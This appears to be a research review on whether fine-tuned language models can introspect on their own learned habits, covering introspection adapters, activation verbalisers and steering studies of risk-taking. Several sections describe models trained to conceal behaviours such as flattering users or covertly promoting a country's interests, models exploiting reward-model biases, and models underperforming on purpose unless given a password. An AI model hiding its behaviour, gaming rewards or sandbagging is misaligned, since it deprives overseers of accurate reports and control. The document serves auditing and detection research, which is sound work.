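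Comparing the self-ratings with each model's worst reply may explain part of this gap. If a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt one time in ten, then at least one of ten replies will be harmful about 65% of the time. "Harmless" would describe such a model's typical reply quite well even when its worst reply is harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues could test this by comparing the self-ratings with the average reply instead.

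Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found an even sharper mismatch. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, and all six resulting models often gave harmful replies. They then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice picked the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, security data and legal data picked the aligned system every time. Yet when sampled ten times per prompt, the security and legal models gave at least one harmful reply to 97% and 92% of prompts, respectively.

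In another test, each model was given one of its own replies and a substitute, and had to pick the one it would be more likely to write. The financial model picked its own reply 99% of the time when that reply was harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless replies 97% of the time and its own harmful ones 14% of the time. Neither model seems to have recognised its own writing; instead, each picked the reply that matched how it described its own character.

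Weckauff and colleagues point out that this requires no access to internal states, because a model that has learned to play a malicious assistant will answer questions about itself as a malicious assistant would. But the character isn't always coherent. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked harmful fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave inconsistent answers that often failed to name their real developer. This looks more like a damaged identity than a new, malicious one.

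### Predicting the first word

A behaviour that isn't tied to a character should make a clearer test. In *Me, Myself, and π* (March 2026), Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its reply would be one of 50 random labels. They then asked it questions that were not in its training data, such as "What will my first word likely be?" Its predictions were more accurate after the fine-tuning than before.

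A simple explanation for the model's success at predicting its first word is that it gives the prediction as the first word of its reply, where it has learned to put the label. It could therefore be right just by responding as it was trained to. Predicting the second word is harder because the model has to give the label one word earlier than it learned to. But the researchers restricted its output to the 50 labels, so it only had to favour the one it had learned to associate with the question.

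### The objection from a shared push

The case for self-knowledge is that the model's description differs so much from its training. The model was fine-tuned only on choosing gambles, yet it can name the habit, rate it from 0 to 100 and say what its fine-tuning was for. When further training changes the habit, the description usually changes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets Betley and colleagues' result as requiring privileged access to the model's internals. It also treats the finding that a steering vector is enough to produce the effect as a sign of an introspective mechanism, like the one that may let models detect injected concepts.

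The same fact supports the opposite conclusion. Let v be the push that fine-tuning adds to the activations. To a first approximation, its effect on two answers is:

log-odds of choosing the gamble = b₁ + w₁·v

log-odds of answering "risk-seeking" = b₂ + w₂·v

Here b₁ and b₂ are the log-odds before fine-tuning, and w₁ and w₂ are the activation directions that each answer depends on. If both answers depend on the model's representation of risk, a single shift towards risk raises both log-odds. Neither equation has a term for the model or its habits. One question that Bozoukov and colleagues used, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", takes a one-word answer and is barely different from offering the model another bet.

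The parallel with concept injection fails here because a vector for risk is closely connected with the word "risk", whereas a vector for capital letters has no obvious connection with the statement "I detect an injected thought". A model needs some further step to make that statement.

In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), Morris and Plunkett warn that a common cause could also explain some questionnaire results. Training could produce a habit and, separately, an accurate description of it. Betley and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves.

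Fine-tuning might have a single effect that makes the model both gamble and describe itself as "risk-seeking". This is harder to rule out than two separate effects, because the report does depend on the shared effect, and removing it would end both the gambling and the report. But the model wouldn't need to represent the fact that it gambles. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with sentiment analysis. A model that labels a film review as negative uses its own activations, as it does in every task, and nobody calls that introspection. On their view, "risk-seeking" could likewise be a label for something active in the model and not a judgement about the model.

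### Preferences too detailed for one push

Plunkett and colleagues' own experiment partly addresses the objection. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights ωᵢ between −100 and 100, and chose the option whose features aᵢ gave the higher total Σ ωᵢaᵢ. The fine-tuning data contained 5,000 choices but did not include the weights.

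In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The answers correlated with the weights that best explained the models' own choices, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models' answers, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result.

A single constant shift in the model's activations can't encode 500 random numbers, but a shift that depends on the character could. For example, the name "Macbeth" might activate a preference for low ceilings that then shapes both the choices and the ratings. It is also debatable whether these preferences are facts about the model, because the prompts ask it to imagine being Macbeth and it may have learned only about Macbeth.

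Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open-weight Qwen3 models and followed the training over time. After 1,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included a report. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not recover in the same way, and those of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices. A learned preference therefore doesn't colour self-descriptions automatically. (When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout, perhaps because it could work through imagined choices.)

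Between the two stages, the network seems to shift where it stores the preferences to earlier layers. When the researchers removed the adapter one layer after another, the later version responded five or six layers earlier in the network than the early one. When they retrained the 14-billion-parameter model, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model already has machinery for putting information into words, and that this machinery can use a preference only if it is available early enough in the network.

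They then tested whether choices and reports have a shared cause. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character, so that both adapters chose well but only one reported accurately. For each adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two sets of estimates had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. The groups' similarity scores overlap, so the method can't yet classify an individual model.

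Choices and reports rely on the same parts of the adapter, which is good evidence that accurate reports don't come from a separate habit of self-description. It isn't evidence against a single push that affects both choices and reports, because that would produce the same overlap.

### Telling self-knowledge from a shared push

One test is to ask the model to rate how risk-seeking other people, other AI systems and its own earlier version are, as well as itself. If fine-tuning has pushed all its answers towards risk, every rating should be higher than it was before fine-tuning. If the model has learned something about itself, its self-rating should change much more than the others. The example questions that Bozoukov and colleagues give for risk and code are all about "you", so their scores can't show which of these happened. Even if the self-rating changed more, that would need checking,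 because a general push towards risk might affect first-person answers more strongly.

A stronger test would look for behaviour that a push towards risk makes less likely, such as setting a low spending limit before trading. If the client wants moderate risk, a risk-seeking model that uses its knowledge of this tendency should set itself a lower limit than a cautious model does. If its behaviour instead comes from a shared push towards risk, it should set a higher limit, since that is the riskier option. The two explanations predict opposite results here, but not for the usual questions about risk.

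If the gambling model set a high limit, it might still have self-knowledge that the push had overridden. The researchers could check by asking both models to set a limit for another adviser, described in the prompt as a gambler. If the gambling model set a low limit for that adviser but a high one for itself, the push alone would not explain its mistake. It would be more likely that the model had failed to apply what it said about itself.

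Some evidence already counts against the simplest version of the objection, that anything that makes a model gamble also makes it call itself a gambler. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found that vectors built from models' own choices strongly changed their bets but had only weak and inconsistent effects on their questionnaire answers.

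## Training a model to report what it has learned

A model fine-tuned to add errors to text when asked to correct spelling may still describe itself only as a helpful assistant. It may lack the information needed for a better description, or it may have the information but be unable to put it into words. One way researchers investigate this is to train models to describe their own fine-tuning, then test whether they can also describe habits that this training didn't cover.

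### Reading a change in the weights

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) developed the method that later work builds on. The researchers made 4,760 variants of a model, each trained to bring up one topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with the right three-digit code. They then trained a single LoRA adapter across 4,660 of the variants so that each variant, with the adapter attached, answered "What topic were you trained on?" with its own topic. Because the question was the same for every variant, the answer could come only from the variant's weights.

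On the 100 remaining variants, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it, on a scale from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. The adapter worked almost as well when an invisible character replaced the code (4.66).

But the topic adapter generalised poorly, scoring 1.25 on variants that had learned a news story, compared with 4.22 for an adapter trained on news stories. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret digits. It got none right in 100 attempts on each of five models, which is no better than guessing. Even with this training, the variants couldn't state the digits their behaviour depended on. A network may be able to recognise a code without being able to produce it, much as a program can check a password against a scrambled copy without storing the password.

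Goel and colleagues argue that any information about a change in the weights must be privileged. This is a reasonable claim about where the information comes from, but it doesn't show that a variant could have used the information to describe itself before it had the adapter.

### One adapter for many habits

In April 2026, Keshav Shenoy and colleagues extended the method in *Introspection Adapters* to larger models and a wider range of habits. It works as follows:

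1. The researchers instruct a model to behave in a certain way, such as downplaying fire risks, and collect its replies. They fine-tune a copy of the model on those replies without the instruction, so the copy learns the habit from examples.
2. They repeat this for other habits. In all they made 682 copies in eight categories, including harmless quirks, harmful characters and habits with secret triggers.
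3. They train one shared adapter across many copies, so that each copy describes its own habit in the first person when asked about its behaviour.
4. They have the adapter describe habits they held back from step 3, and another language model grades the descriptions from 1 to 10. Preference training then favours descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least 2 points lower. This is meant to reduce invented reports.
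5. They attach the finished adapter to new fine-tuned models and ask the same kinds of questions.

Step 3 minimises

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

Here M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that gave copy i its habit, A is the shared adapter, x is the question, and y is the correct description. The formula averages over copies and questions, and it is lowest when the copies give the correct descriptions high probability. This training changes only A.

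Without an adapter, Qwen3 models described their habits correctly less than 10% of the time at all three sizes tested. With an adapter trained only as far as step 3, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was correct 37.7% of the time and the 14-billion-parameter model 77.3%. Larger models benefited more from the training, although they were no better at describing themselves without it.

The adapter had been trained on other habits of the same kinds, but not on these. In a separate test with the 14-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised the success rate on such habits from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, a collection of models with less familiar habits, success rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

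### Models trained to deny their behaviour

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattering users or covertly promoting a country's interests. Its developers also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. With an adapter made for this larger model, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once.

That is a low standard, because someone who doesn't know the behaviour must still pick the correct description out of many wrong ones. An automated investigator using the adapter made ten guesses about each model, and at least one was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. This shows that training a model to deny a behaviour doesn't necessarily erase the information about it. But because the adapter both overrides the denial and teaches models to describe habits, the result doesn't show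 whether the models already had a way to report the behaviour that the denial was blocking.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. The trained model had 52 related habits. Across 100 questions, it reported 2 of these habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never reported trying to earn a high score. Either the adapter failed to elicit this goal, or the model had learned the habits without representing their purpose.

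The adapter can sometimes describe behaviours that were present before any of the copies were made. The researchers tested this by starting from two AuditBench models and training new adapters to report only the behaviours they added. With these adapters, the models reported their original behaviour 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers introduced the same behaviours after training the adapter.

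The lower rates are in one way more impressive, because nothing in the adapter's training taught it to report the original behaviour. That behaviour was present throughout the training, but none of the correct answers mentioned it. However, the 0% baseline comes from the models without an adapter. A better baseline would be how often the adapter gives the same descriptions of models that lack those behaviours.

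### Reports that echo the training

That baseline matters because models with introspection adapters often report habits they don't have. When Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to the original model, many of the model's reports described habits from the adapter's training set.

An adapter was also tested on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. The adapter's training had included model copies that failed certain questions unless the user gave a password. Its descriptions of the new models followed the same pattern, reusing question types and passwords from its training. Some kind of deliberate underperformance was reported in 33.0% of its answers about these models, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not underperform. If one model in ten underperforms on purpose, a single such report raises the probability that a model is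 doing so from 10% to only about 19%.

In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested a released introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers was right. The adapter scored 1.00 on two of the models, one that formats replies like a computer terminal and one that mixes French phrases into English replies. It scored 0.00 on a model that switches to French entirely.

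The adapter was probably trained on both behaviours with perfect scores, judging by the default settings in the released code, but Kutsyk and Zieliński could not confirm this. It scored near zero on a third behaviour from the same collection, which was apparently not in its training set. Changing only the LoRA settings used to train the French-phrases model cut the adapter's success rate from near-perfect to almost zero. Like the quantisation adapter that failed on unseen methods, this adapter seems to have learned the traces left by a particular way of training.

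Their own method trains a separate adapter for each model without using descriptions of behaviour. They extract a direction for the behaviour from prompts in the model's fine-tuning data and neutral prompts, as they would for a steering vector. They then train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. Another part of the training keeps the model describing the behaviour, such as answering in French, instead of performing it.

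This method averaged 0.66 across the eight models, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and invented behaviours in 29% of answers instead of 59%. In versions of the French-switching model saved during fine-tuning, the method's success stayed at or below 0.08 until the model had learned to switch languages, and then rose above 0.50. This suggests that the reports don't simply repeat the training data. But the method holds a direction for the behaviour in the activations while the model answers, much as concept injection does, so the model might name whatever that direction represents without treating it as its own habit.

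### Changes that nobody planned

Fine-tuning can also unintentionally make a model more or less safe. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues collected 213 fine-tuned models from the public site Hugging Face. They sent each model harmful requests in 13 categories and compared its replies with those of the original model. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

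Yoshida and colleagues built a "delta-aware" adapter that receives the fine-tuning's contribution separately, unlike the standard adapter, which only works alongside the fine-tuning. The table shows results for new models and new categories of request. The balanced score counts rare and common answers equally, so a model that always gives the same answer scores poorly.

| | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: balanced score | Gemma 3 12B: accuracy | Gemma 3 12B: balanced score |
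|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest training answer | 48.4% | 21.7% | 51.0% | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuned model without an adapter | 22.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% | 18.0% |
| Probe | 45.0% | 39.4% | 47.1% | 33.1% |
| Standard adapter | 47.0% | 33.8% | 43.6% | 36.7% |
| Delta-aware adapter | 56.3% | 43.5% | 51.9% | 26.3% |

Both adapters did much better than the models alone, but the standard one was less accurate than always giving the most common answer. The delta-aware adapter clearly helped Qwen, while its results for Gemma were mixed. For models seen in training, the probe had the best average across all measures on new categories.

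The probe is the most important comparison because its success shows only that the activations encode the safety change. If an adapter trained on the same labelled models recovers about as much information, it is in effect a probe whose output is sentences, although adapters can also generate detailed descriptions of how a model has changed.

### Did the model know all along?

Shenoy and colleagues think their adapters bring out an ability the models already have, because very small adapters work fairly well. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding the same vector to the activations at one layer for every copy and every question made correct descriptions about 2.4 times as frequent.

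The vector is the best evidence for their view. Like the vector that raised Gemma's detection of injected concepts, it contains no information about the particular case, so the model's existing mechanisms must have done the interpreting. However, the effect was modest, since if the rate without the vector was below 10%, as in the comparison of model sizes, the rate with it was below 24%.

Shenoy and colleagues also looked at which words a model's activations favour at each layer. One copy had learned to attach a safety warning to every sentence. Even without an adapter, words related to this habit appeared in its middle layers while it answered a question about itself, then faded before the final layers. Shenoy and colleagues see this as self-knowledge that failed to reach the output. But this copy adds warnings to everything it writes, so the words could equally be the start of another warning,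 which would be evidence of the habit rather than of knowledge about it.

Yoshida and colleagues studied the mechanism by swapping activations between pairs of models, one that had become safer and one that had become riskier. The choice between "safer" and "riskier" depended mainly on what the original weights computed in the late layers, and less on the adapter's output there. This is consistent with the adapter using computations the original model could already perform, but by the late layers the adapter has already changed the activations that the original weights receive.

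The opposite view is that the training supplies the missing skill. Singh and colleagues exclude models fine-tuned for introspection tasks from their tests because fine-tuning may install a mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general capacity. The simplest such mechanism would be a table matching traces in the weights to stored descriptions. A table couldn't produce correct descriptions of habits outside the training set, but the adapter might have learned a more general way to translate traces into words.

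An outside program can do some of this translation. A natural language autoencoder has a verbaliser, which describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor, which estimates the activation from that description. Both are trained to make the estimate accurate. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied verbalisers trained only on original models to the difference in activations between each original model and versions of it fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The verbalisers recovered the word for most of these versions, and could do so before the fine-tuned model had written anything.

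Fine-tuning must therefore leave a trace that is partly in terms the original model already uses, as the push towards caution seemed to be in the betting experiments. This suggests an explanation between the two views, in which fine-tuning makes a concept such as French more active and the adapter teaches the model to say "I tend to" before whatever stands out. The model would then supply the content of the report, while the claim that it describes the model's own behaviour would come from the adapter.

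This would explain why adapters often describe a habit but miss its trigger. Shenoy and colleagues tested models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Some of the adapter's answers described models that comply too readily, but none mentioned the cipher.

### Identifying without explaining

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an internal state without correctly explaining what it does. Suppose a verbaliser writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the first part alone. If so, replacing the second part with a false account of the state's purpose needn't lower the reconstruction score.

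The argument doesn't apply directly to introspection adapters, since their training uses correct descriptions of habits and penalises wrong ones. But those descriptions say what the researchers tried to teach, which is not always what the copy does. Some copies never showed their intended habit when tested, but Shenoy and colleagues still trained the adapter to report it. (Excluding such copies from one category made little difference to the results.) An adapter can therefore succeed in training by identifying which fine-tuning a copy received, even when the copy doesn't have the habit it reports.

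Šekrst and Geld propose that researchers separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that says what it does, and test the latter by changing the state and observing the model. They also want researchers to publish how often verbalisers make false claims that can be checked, and to demand stronger evidence when more depends on the answer. For introspection adapters, several comparisons would separate knowledge of a habit from recognition of a trace:

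| Test | If the adapter reports the model's own habit | If it recognises traces of training |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that received the training but didn't acquire the habit | It rarely reports the habit | It reports the habit about as often as usual |
| The same habit taught by a different method | It still reports the habit | It often fails |
| Copies with other habits, asked the same questions | It rarely gives this description | It gives this description whenever the traces look similar |

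The results so far are mixed. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method did well on a version of the test in the first row, while the introspection adapter failed one test of the kind in the second row. But introspection adapters got correct descriptions from many AuditBench models, whose developers had used different training methods.

Experiments with verbalisers show why the comparison in the third row is needed. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) taught a verbaliser facts about invented people and had it read the activations of a model that had never learned them. Those activations should not have contained the facts, but one type of verbaliser still gave the right answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Guessing explains some of this, because each kind had at most ten possible answers. When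 only the model being read knew facts about invented people, the verbalisers scored zero. They seem to have answered mostly from their own knowledge. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) traces such errors to training that combines reading activations with answering questions, and instead has the verbaliser write its description without seeing the question.

A harder problem is telling whether a model knows about its own habit or only has a related concept active. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) showed that training 3% to 25% of an adapter's parameters on examples of a behaviour can reveal whether a model already has that behaviour hidden. Researchers could use similarly restricted training to teach a model that sometimes switches to French to say "I sometimes switch to French", and an identical model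 to say "My users sometimes switch to French". Both statements are about French, but only the first describes the model. If the true statement took much less training than the false one, and models without the habit showed no such gap, then an active concept of French would not be enough to explain the difference.

Researchers could also test whether training a model to report a habit changes what it does. Suppose a model adds errors when asked to correct spelling, and it can pass tasks to a reliable colleague. With the adapter attached, it may correctly describe its habit and still keep the spelling tasks. In that case, the adapter would have enabled it to report the habit but not to use that knowledge. If it began to hand over the spelling tasks, and a model with a different habit did not, the training would have improved its use of self-knowledge as well as its reports.

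## How self-facts are represented, and a test by steering

A model that learns to report its spelling habit might still keep the spelling tasks. It could hold a single record of the habit that affects its answers but not its choices, or the training could have added a second record that affects only its answers. Both possibilities produce the same behaviour, but changing the model's activations should give different results in each case.

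### Six accounts of the gap

The experiments on report and use suggest six explanations of why the two come apart:

- One representation with two read-outs: the model encodes the self-fact once, and its answers and actions draw on it separately.
- Two representations: one version of the fact shapes the model's answers and another shapes its actions, so one can be wrong while the other is right.
- A bare disposition: a tendency, such as a pull towards risk, affects everything the model writes, including its answers about itself. Nothing in the model represents the fact that it has this tendency.
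- A generic picture and a policy: the answers come from what the model has learned about AI assistants, and the actions come from habits specific to the task.
- A suppressed report: the model could state the fact, but training has taught it to answer differently.
- Two ways of asking: the question and the task differ in subject, format or context, so they measure different things. The questionnaire study by Kocielnik and colleagues took up this possibility because earlier comparisons had used separate conversations with poorly matched contexts.

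| Account | Single dissociation | Double dissociation | Training a report | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One representation, two read-outs | Yes, if one read-out is poor | Only if the read-outs change | Helps, and carries over to untrained self-facts | A direction for the fact moves both outputs |
| Two representations | Yes | Yes | Changes reports and leaves actions alone | Different directions move each output |
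| Bare disposition | Yes, if it barely affects one task | Not if it pushes both outputs the same way | Has to teach the model that the tendency is its own | One direction moves both outputs, and answers about other people too |
| Generic picture and a policy | Yes | Yes | Works for trained facts and fails for others | Descriptions of a character move reports, and directions from choices move actions |
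| Suppressed report | Yes, but only use without report | Only if the same training improves actions | Works quickly, as does removing the denial | Removing the denial improves reports and leaves actions alone |
| Two ways of asking | Yes, until the questions match | Yes, until the questions match | Unnecessary with a better question | One direction moves both outputs once the questions match |

More than one account can be true of the same model. For example, a model might suppress reports about its feelings and also have only a generic picture of how often it gives in to users.

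Plunkett and colleagues taught two models the preferences of 100 invented characters, then fine-tuned the models again on examples of accurate reports. According to Singh and colleagues, the correlation between reports and choices in subject areas outside those examples rose from 0.54 to 0.74 in one model and from 0.50 to 0.75 in the other. It also rose for preferences the models had before any of the fine-tuning, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Memorised statements can't explain this second rise, because the training never covered those preferences. The result is consistent with the models already having a representation of their preferences but drawing on it poorly in their reports, though they may also have learned to use the rating scale better.

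### Four models, two gambling tasks and two questionnaires

The main evidence on steering comes from a study of risk-taking that Kocielnik and colleagues published in October 2026. They added the same vector to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire and while it gambled. The two tasks took place in separate conversations, so the questionnaire couldn't prime the gambling. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B, all open-weight chat models.

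In one gambling task, the model sees how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards and how much each kind of card is worth, then says how many it would turn over. In the other, it says how many times it would pump up a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. If k is the number of cards or pumps and K the maximum, the score is

log P(k > K/2) − log P(k ≤ K/2)

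The researchers read these probabilities directly from the model's output, so the score doesn't depend on which answer it happens to sample.

The researchers measured self-report with a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 30-item questionnaire about risky activities, such as betting a day's income on horses. The Big Five items never mention risk. They scored these items by how closely the answers resembled those of human risk-takers, who tend to be more extraverted and open, and less agreeable, conscientious and neurotic.

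They derived directions in nine ways, which fall into four families:

- Two methods used task instructions, such as telling the model to take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible, contrasted with instructions to be cautious.
- Two methods used the model's own choices. One ranked 32 card games by how many cards the model would turn over, then subtracted its average activations on the lower half from those on the upper half. The other trained a probe to tell such halves apart.
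- Three methods used descriptions of a risk-taker, such as someone who happily bets a large sum on one hand of cards.
- Two methods used Big Five descriptions that never mention risk.

The researchers added each direction to a band of middle layers at every token:

h′ = h + ασv̂

Here h is the original activation, v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, σ is how much the activations normally vary along that direction, and α is the steering strength, which was 1 in the main experiments. The researchers then repeated the test with the direction subtracted. The direction's effect is the difference between the two scores.

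Steering with any vector disturbs a model somewhat, so they also tried eight random vectors in each model. They divided every effect by the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects on the same measure, and counted it only if the ratio exceeded 3.5 in the intended direction. This cut-off matches a 1% two-sided test with eight random vectors. Each result is an average over 20 variations in the wording or method used to derive the vector, the layers steered and the role given to the model.

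### What each direction moved

The table gives the median effect for each family, in units of the random directions' spread:

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 |

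The researchers tested five steering methods based on the two kinds of trait description, using four models and two tasks. None of the 40 cases changed behaviour by more than the cut-off. On the two questionnaires, the same methods changed self-report by more than the cut-off in 31 of 40 cases. Directions from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 cases but hardly changed self-report. Task instructions changed behaviour in 11 of 16 cases and self-report in 24 of 32.

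The researchers tried doses from 0.5 to 8, and the average effect of trait descriptions on behaviour never exceeded 1.3, so a low dose doesn't explain the missing effects. Some individual cases passed the cut-off at higher doses, but not always towards risk, since three of the trait directions made Qwen turn over fewer cards.

However, putting the same text in the prompt typically had 11 times the effect of steering at the standard dose. Steering and prompting still gave similar rankings by how far they favoured behaviour over self-report (correlation 0.62). Trait descriptions in a prompt also changed self-report far more than behaviour, but they did change behaviour somewhat. The "none of 40" result therefore shows only that these vectors failed to change the gambling, and trait descriptions may still influence it.

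Steering can also move what a model says about its risk-taking and how much risk it takes in opposite directions.

### Risk or just large numbers

The exception was task instructions, which changed both outputs. This seems to support a single representation, but an instruction to flip as many cards as possible is also an instruction to give a large number. To separate risk-taking from number size, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions from surface features of the tasks and questionnaires. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same instruction using "few". Neither instruction mentions risk, yet this direction changed the card task results more than the explicit command to take risks did (2.9 against 1.9).

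They then subtracted any part of each vector that lay along these 12 directions. The task-instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18% to 47%), or 14% when the average gives more weight to the vectors with the largest original effects. The average remaining effect on behaviour did not pass the cut-off at any dose. The same vectors kept about 65% of their effect on self-report.

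Some of what the subtraction removed may have been genuine risk-taking, since taking more risk in the card task means turning over more cards. But the subtraction doesn't eliminate the effect of every vector that changes card choices, because vectors derived from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect.

Surface features also affect questionnaire scores. Vectors built from instructions to choose large numbers changed the Big Five score by 0.11 to 0.29, while vectors meant to capture risk or personality changed it by 0.15 to 0.44. A change in self-report therefore doesn't prove that a vector altered how the model represents its own character.

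### Separate directions and shared computation

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Directions that changed behaviour were also nearly perpendicular to directions from trait descriptions. Directions that changed the same output were more alike, with an absolute cosine similarity 0.41 higher on average.

Subtracting one group's directions from the other's vectors confirmed that the overlap mattered little. Without any component along the trait directions, the task-instruction vectors kept 97% of their effect on behaviour and the own-choice vectors kept 92%. Without any component along the own-choice directions, the task-instruction vectors kept 102% of their effect on self-report, which is within the margin of error of 100%.

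Nearly perpendicular directions can represent the same thing. The vectors that Wang and colleagues trained for a single task were dissimilar too, and another search found more than 800 perpendicular vectors that all make a model write code. Even in the steering study, the task-instruction and own-choice vectors were nearly unrelated, though both changed card choices. The geometry shows that researchers can produce the two outputs using separate directions, and many directions may work for each.

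The routes can also meet later in the network. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues removed the own-choice directions from the model's activations at every layer and token, instead of from the added vector. The task-instruction vectors then kept only 29% of their effect on self-report, compared with 102% when the researchers edited only the vector. Self-report therefore seems to depend on something that the own-choice directions also capture, even though the added vector doesn't contain it.

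This shared computation may have little to do with risk. Removing the 12 surface-feature directions from the activations eliminated steering's effect on self-report, while removing 12 random directions left 99% of it. Every measure in the study requires a number or a rating, so the shared computation may be whatever turns an internal change into a higher or lower number. Removing the surface-feature directions also shifted the models' answers when no steering vector was present, which makes the loss of the steering effect harder to interpret. Kocielnik and colleagues did not run the same check on the 29% result, which they leave unexplained.

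### Judging it as a double dissociation

The result meets the definition of a crossover because trait directions had a larger effect on self-report than directions from the model's own choices (6.6 and 8.9 against 1.8) and a smaller effect on behaviour (0.7 and 0.4 against 42.1). The researchers grouped the methods by source rather than searching a large collection for an odd pair.

The self-report half of the crossover is less certain. In Qwen and OLMo, two of the trait directions had effects of only −4.3 to 1.2 on the questionnaire about risky activities. The random directions are also a poor comparison for that questionnaire, because the models they affected most were not the ones the other directions affected most. The contrast is clearer on the Big Five.

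Task instructions raised both behaviour and self-report compared with random directions. Own-choice directions raised behaviour more than task instructions did, but raised self-report less, a pattern called a reversed association. This crossover rules out a single level of risk-seeking that raises both outputs. A trade-off in which one quantity steadily raises behaviour and lowers self-report is also ruled out, because task instructions raised both.

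This result weakens two of the accounts for these models. In one, a single representation of general risk-taking has two working read-outs. In the other, a bare disposition affects both answers and gambles. Under either account, steering along a direction for risk-taking should have changed both outputs. Either account could still hold if none of the nine methods found the right direction, which is possible because each method picks up whatever differs between two sets of examples.

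The results could mean that the model has two representations, or that it has a generic picture of AI and a separate policy. To tell these apart, researchers could steer the model with a trait direction and ask it about AI systems in general as well as about "you". Blandfort and Pawar asked both kinds of question, but without steering. If both answers moved equally, steering would have changed a general picture of AI. If only the answer about "you" moved, the model would be more likely to have a separate description of itself. The study did not include this comparison.

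Suppression is largely untested. Steering along trait directions readily moved the questionnaire scores, so training hasn't simply fixed the answers, but it could still block information about the model's actual choices. Zou and colleagues interpret their injection experiments as evidence that models regulate the reporting of internal information before they answer. The weak effect of own-choice directions on self-report doesn't show that the information is unavailable. Kutsyk and Zieliński got models to report hidden behaviours by training an adapter to keep a behaviour's direction active. Replacing that direction with a random one produced no reports, so the content of the direction mattered. But steering with the same components and no trained adapter also failed on the one dataset they tried.

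The most serious alternative explanation is still that the gap comes from asking in two different ways. Using the same vector in both settings rules out one version of this explanation, that the gap arises only because the model wasn't steered the same way in both. But the questions still don't match, because neither questionnaire asks "How many cards would you turn over in this game?", the direct measure that corresponds to the card task.

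The mismatch matters because the own-choice directions were narrow. On the other gambling task, they had only 7% of the effect of directions made for that task. A model steered with the card-game direction turns over more cards but hardly pumps the balloon more. If its self-report then shows no increase in its likelihood of betting on horses, that report may well be accurate. The weak effect on self-report could therefore mean that the model correctly answered a question about behavior that the steering had barely changed.

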